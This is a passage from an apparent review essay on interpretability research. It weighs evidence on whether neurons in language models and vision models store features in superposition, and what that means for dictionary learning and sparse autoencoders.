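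Prieto and colleagues tested this on realistic data by training autoencoders on lists of which of 10,000 common words appear in each stretch of Wikipedia text. In the learned representation, the months formed a circle, because neighbouring months tend to appear together, and "Christmas" lay near "December". The presence of "December" helped the network reconstruct "Christmas", but when all twelve months were present, their effects nearly cancelled, so the network did not output "Christmas" by mistake.

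The network relied on context even more for rarer words. It could hardly reconstruct "Beatles" when that was the only word in the list, but did much better when related words were present. A ReLU and a negative bias kept it from outputting "Beatles" when only the related words appeared.

In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear readout could recover the 522 most frequent words to a lenient standard, and another 4,073 needed a nonlinear readout. That is more than five recoverable words per dimension, so this network uses superposition. But its only task was to compress word lists, and Prieto and colleagues say their setting does not capture the full richness of language models.

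These results matter for dictionary learning because related features have similar directions, and a sparsity penalty tends to merge features that are active together. They also complicate the count Shi and colleagues propose, because two nearly identical properties can both be read from one dimension. A convincing count must therefore use features that vary separately.

### The case that neurons were clean all along

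Cammarata, who helped find the original examples of superposition, now argues that the field misinterpreted them. The first published example was a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car detector seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, apparently storing the car feature there for later layers to recover. On re-examination, no later neuron uses that combination. Cammarata knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

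Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer seemed interpretable. Cammarata attributes this to faults in the architecture and weak tools. With improvements to the architecture, but no change in size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret.

The most telling evidence comes from changing the network's size. Superposition predicts that a smaller network will pack more unrelated features into each neuron. But when Cammarata trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes, neurons in the smaller ones responded to broader categories instead. For example, one neuron responded to many kinds of car, while a larger network had separate neurons for specific cars.

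Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity in language models to growth, in which a neuron acquires new meanings during training in addition to its old ones. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. Someone who sees the neuron only after training may think its meanings are an arbitrary mixture.

Cammarata and colleagues treat a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles", since the two can have different roles. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, they judged that about 90% of poles have one main role, often with minor related ones, about 7% have two related roles, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

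Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. The researchers then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them, which they tested in three ways:

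- A language model used the description to tell whether the neuron would be active in a passage, with 95% accuracy against random text.
- Activations simulated from the description, for the range where the neuron is strongly active, repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.
- Texts written from the description activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

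Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They found that about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B account almost completely for its choice between singular and plural verbs. Circuits made of SAE latents were no smaller. Earlier comparisons used the MLP block's output, where the neurons' contributions are already mixed, and this made circuits about 100 times larger.

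Shone and Dunlap studied neurons' output vectors. Each neuron has only one, so a neuron that served two unrelated features would have to carry both concepts in it, and would promote the second whenever it was active for the first. They found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This is good evidence against arbitrary packing, though they interpreted each vector by its effect on the model's words and could have missed anything that words do not express.

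### How much the neuron results establish

Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations to include. The weakest point is the judgement of whether meanings are related, because a chain of associations can connect almost any two meanings after the fact. The claim that they are related therefore needs a test it could fail, such as predicting a neuron's next offshoot during training.

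Another test is to apply the same procedure to random directions. Annotators of BERT saw patterns in random directions as often as in real coordinates. Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines in their analysis of what neurons do. Such a baseline matters for the descriptions too, because any direction's strongest examples are easy to tell from random text if they share a topic. The simulation test is more demanding, since it requires predicting the neuron's value on each token and checking the effect on the model.

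In a published reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) questions how general the sparsity result is. The reply measures how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The 92.2% figure also leaves out an expert that is active on every token. With that expert included, the model in Goodfire's test keeps about 18% of its active neurons.

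These figures suggest that a complete account of one token would take a lot of work, but they do not show that any neuron serves unrelated functions. inneratom-ai has not yet tested the 90% claim and plans a separate labelling study. Replying in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) accepts much of the work but regrets that nobody can tell whether it applies to models with unpublished architectures.

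Even if each neuron represented only one feature, the residual stream could still use superposition. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, all writing to a stream with 5,376 dimensions, so their output vectors must overlap heavily. The number of neurons is not a count of features, since many neurons may write the same thing, but there is much more reason for compression in the stream than in the neurons.

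In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) takes this middle position. She expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not in the neurons. Her main reason is that superposition everywhere would create too much noise, and correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. Her view fits both the evidence from neurons and the unused connections in Haiku, but it rests on an argument about efficiency rather than a measurement.

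### What each answer means for dictionaries

If MLP neurons do store features in superposition, reading the neurons one by one will always mix features, and researchers need a dictionary with more entries than the layer has neurons. The dictionary must also handle correlated features. It may still fail to recover some features, as happened with "Beatles" when its context was missing.

If the neurons are mostly clean, they have advantages over a dictionary trained on the same layer: they need no training, leave no reconstruction error, and are the same in every analysis of the model. Transcoders would also lose part of their purpose, because researchers could trace circuits through the neurons. Shone and Dunlap report that steering a model with neurons works about as well as steering it with trained methods, although classifiers trained on labelled examples usually detect harmful text better.

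Linsefors thinks dictionaries are still necessary for the residual stream. They may be useful there even without superposition, because researchers still have to find the right axes. A dictionary can also group neurons that work together or give a shorter description of what they do. Olshausen and Field's algorithm found edges in photographs, although no network had stored those edges in superposition in the pixels. Dictionaries helped in CLIP even when they had no more latents than dimensions.

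Finding a curved feature does not show whether a network stores features in superposition. A network that adds numbers on a circle may store only a sine and a cosine, in two dimensions that no other feature uses. Prieto and colleagues found such circles in a network trained on modular addition, where the inputs were uncorrelated and the circles did not depend on superposition. But a network can also store many circles in overlapping planes.
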